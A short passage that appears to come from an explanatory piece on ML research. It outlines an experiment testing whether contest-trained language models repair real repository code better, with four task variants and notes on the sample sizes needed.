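| Relevant files supplied | Read the code and repair it | Also infer what the user wants |
| Whole repository supplied | Also find the relevant code | Do all of these |

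If training on contests improves general reasoning, the contest-trained copy should beat the untrained one in all four versions. If its advantage disappears when it has to search the whole repository, the missing skill is navigation. If the advantage disappears when the original issue replaces the complete description, the missing skill is inferring intent. If the contest-trained copy does better on contests but in none of the four versions, that would suggest it has trouble reading and changing unfamiliar code even when the task is fully specified.

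The experiment would have to be large, because the effects seen so far are small. If two copies of the model each attempt 500 tasks once and succeed about half the time, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of up to 3.2 percentage points. Forty attempts per task would reduce this to about half a point. The researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, since two runs on the same data can produce different models.
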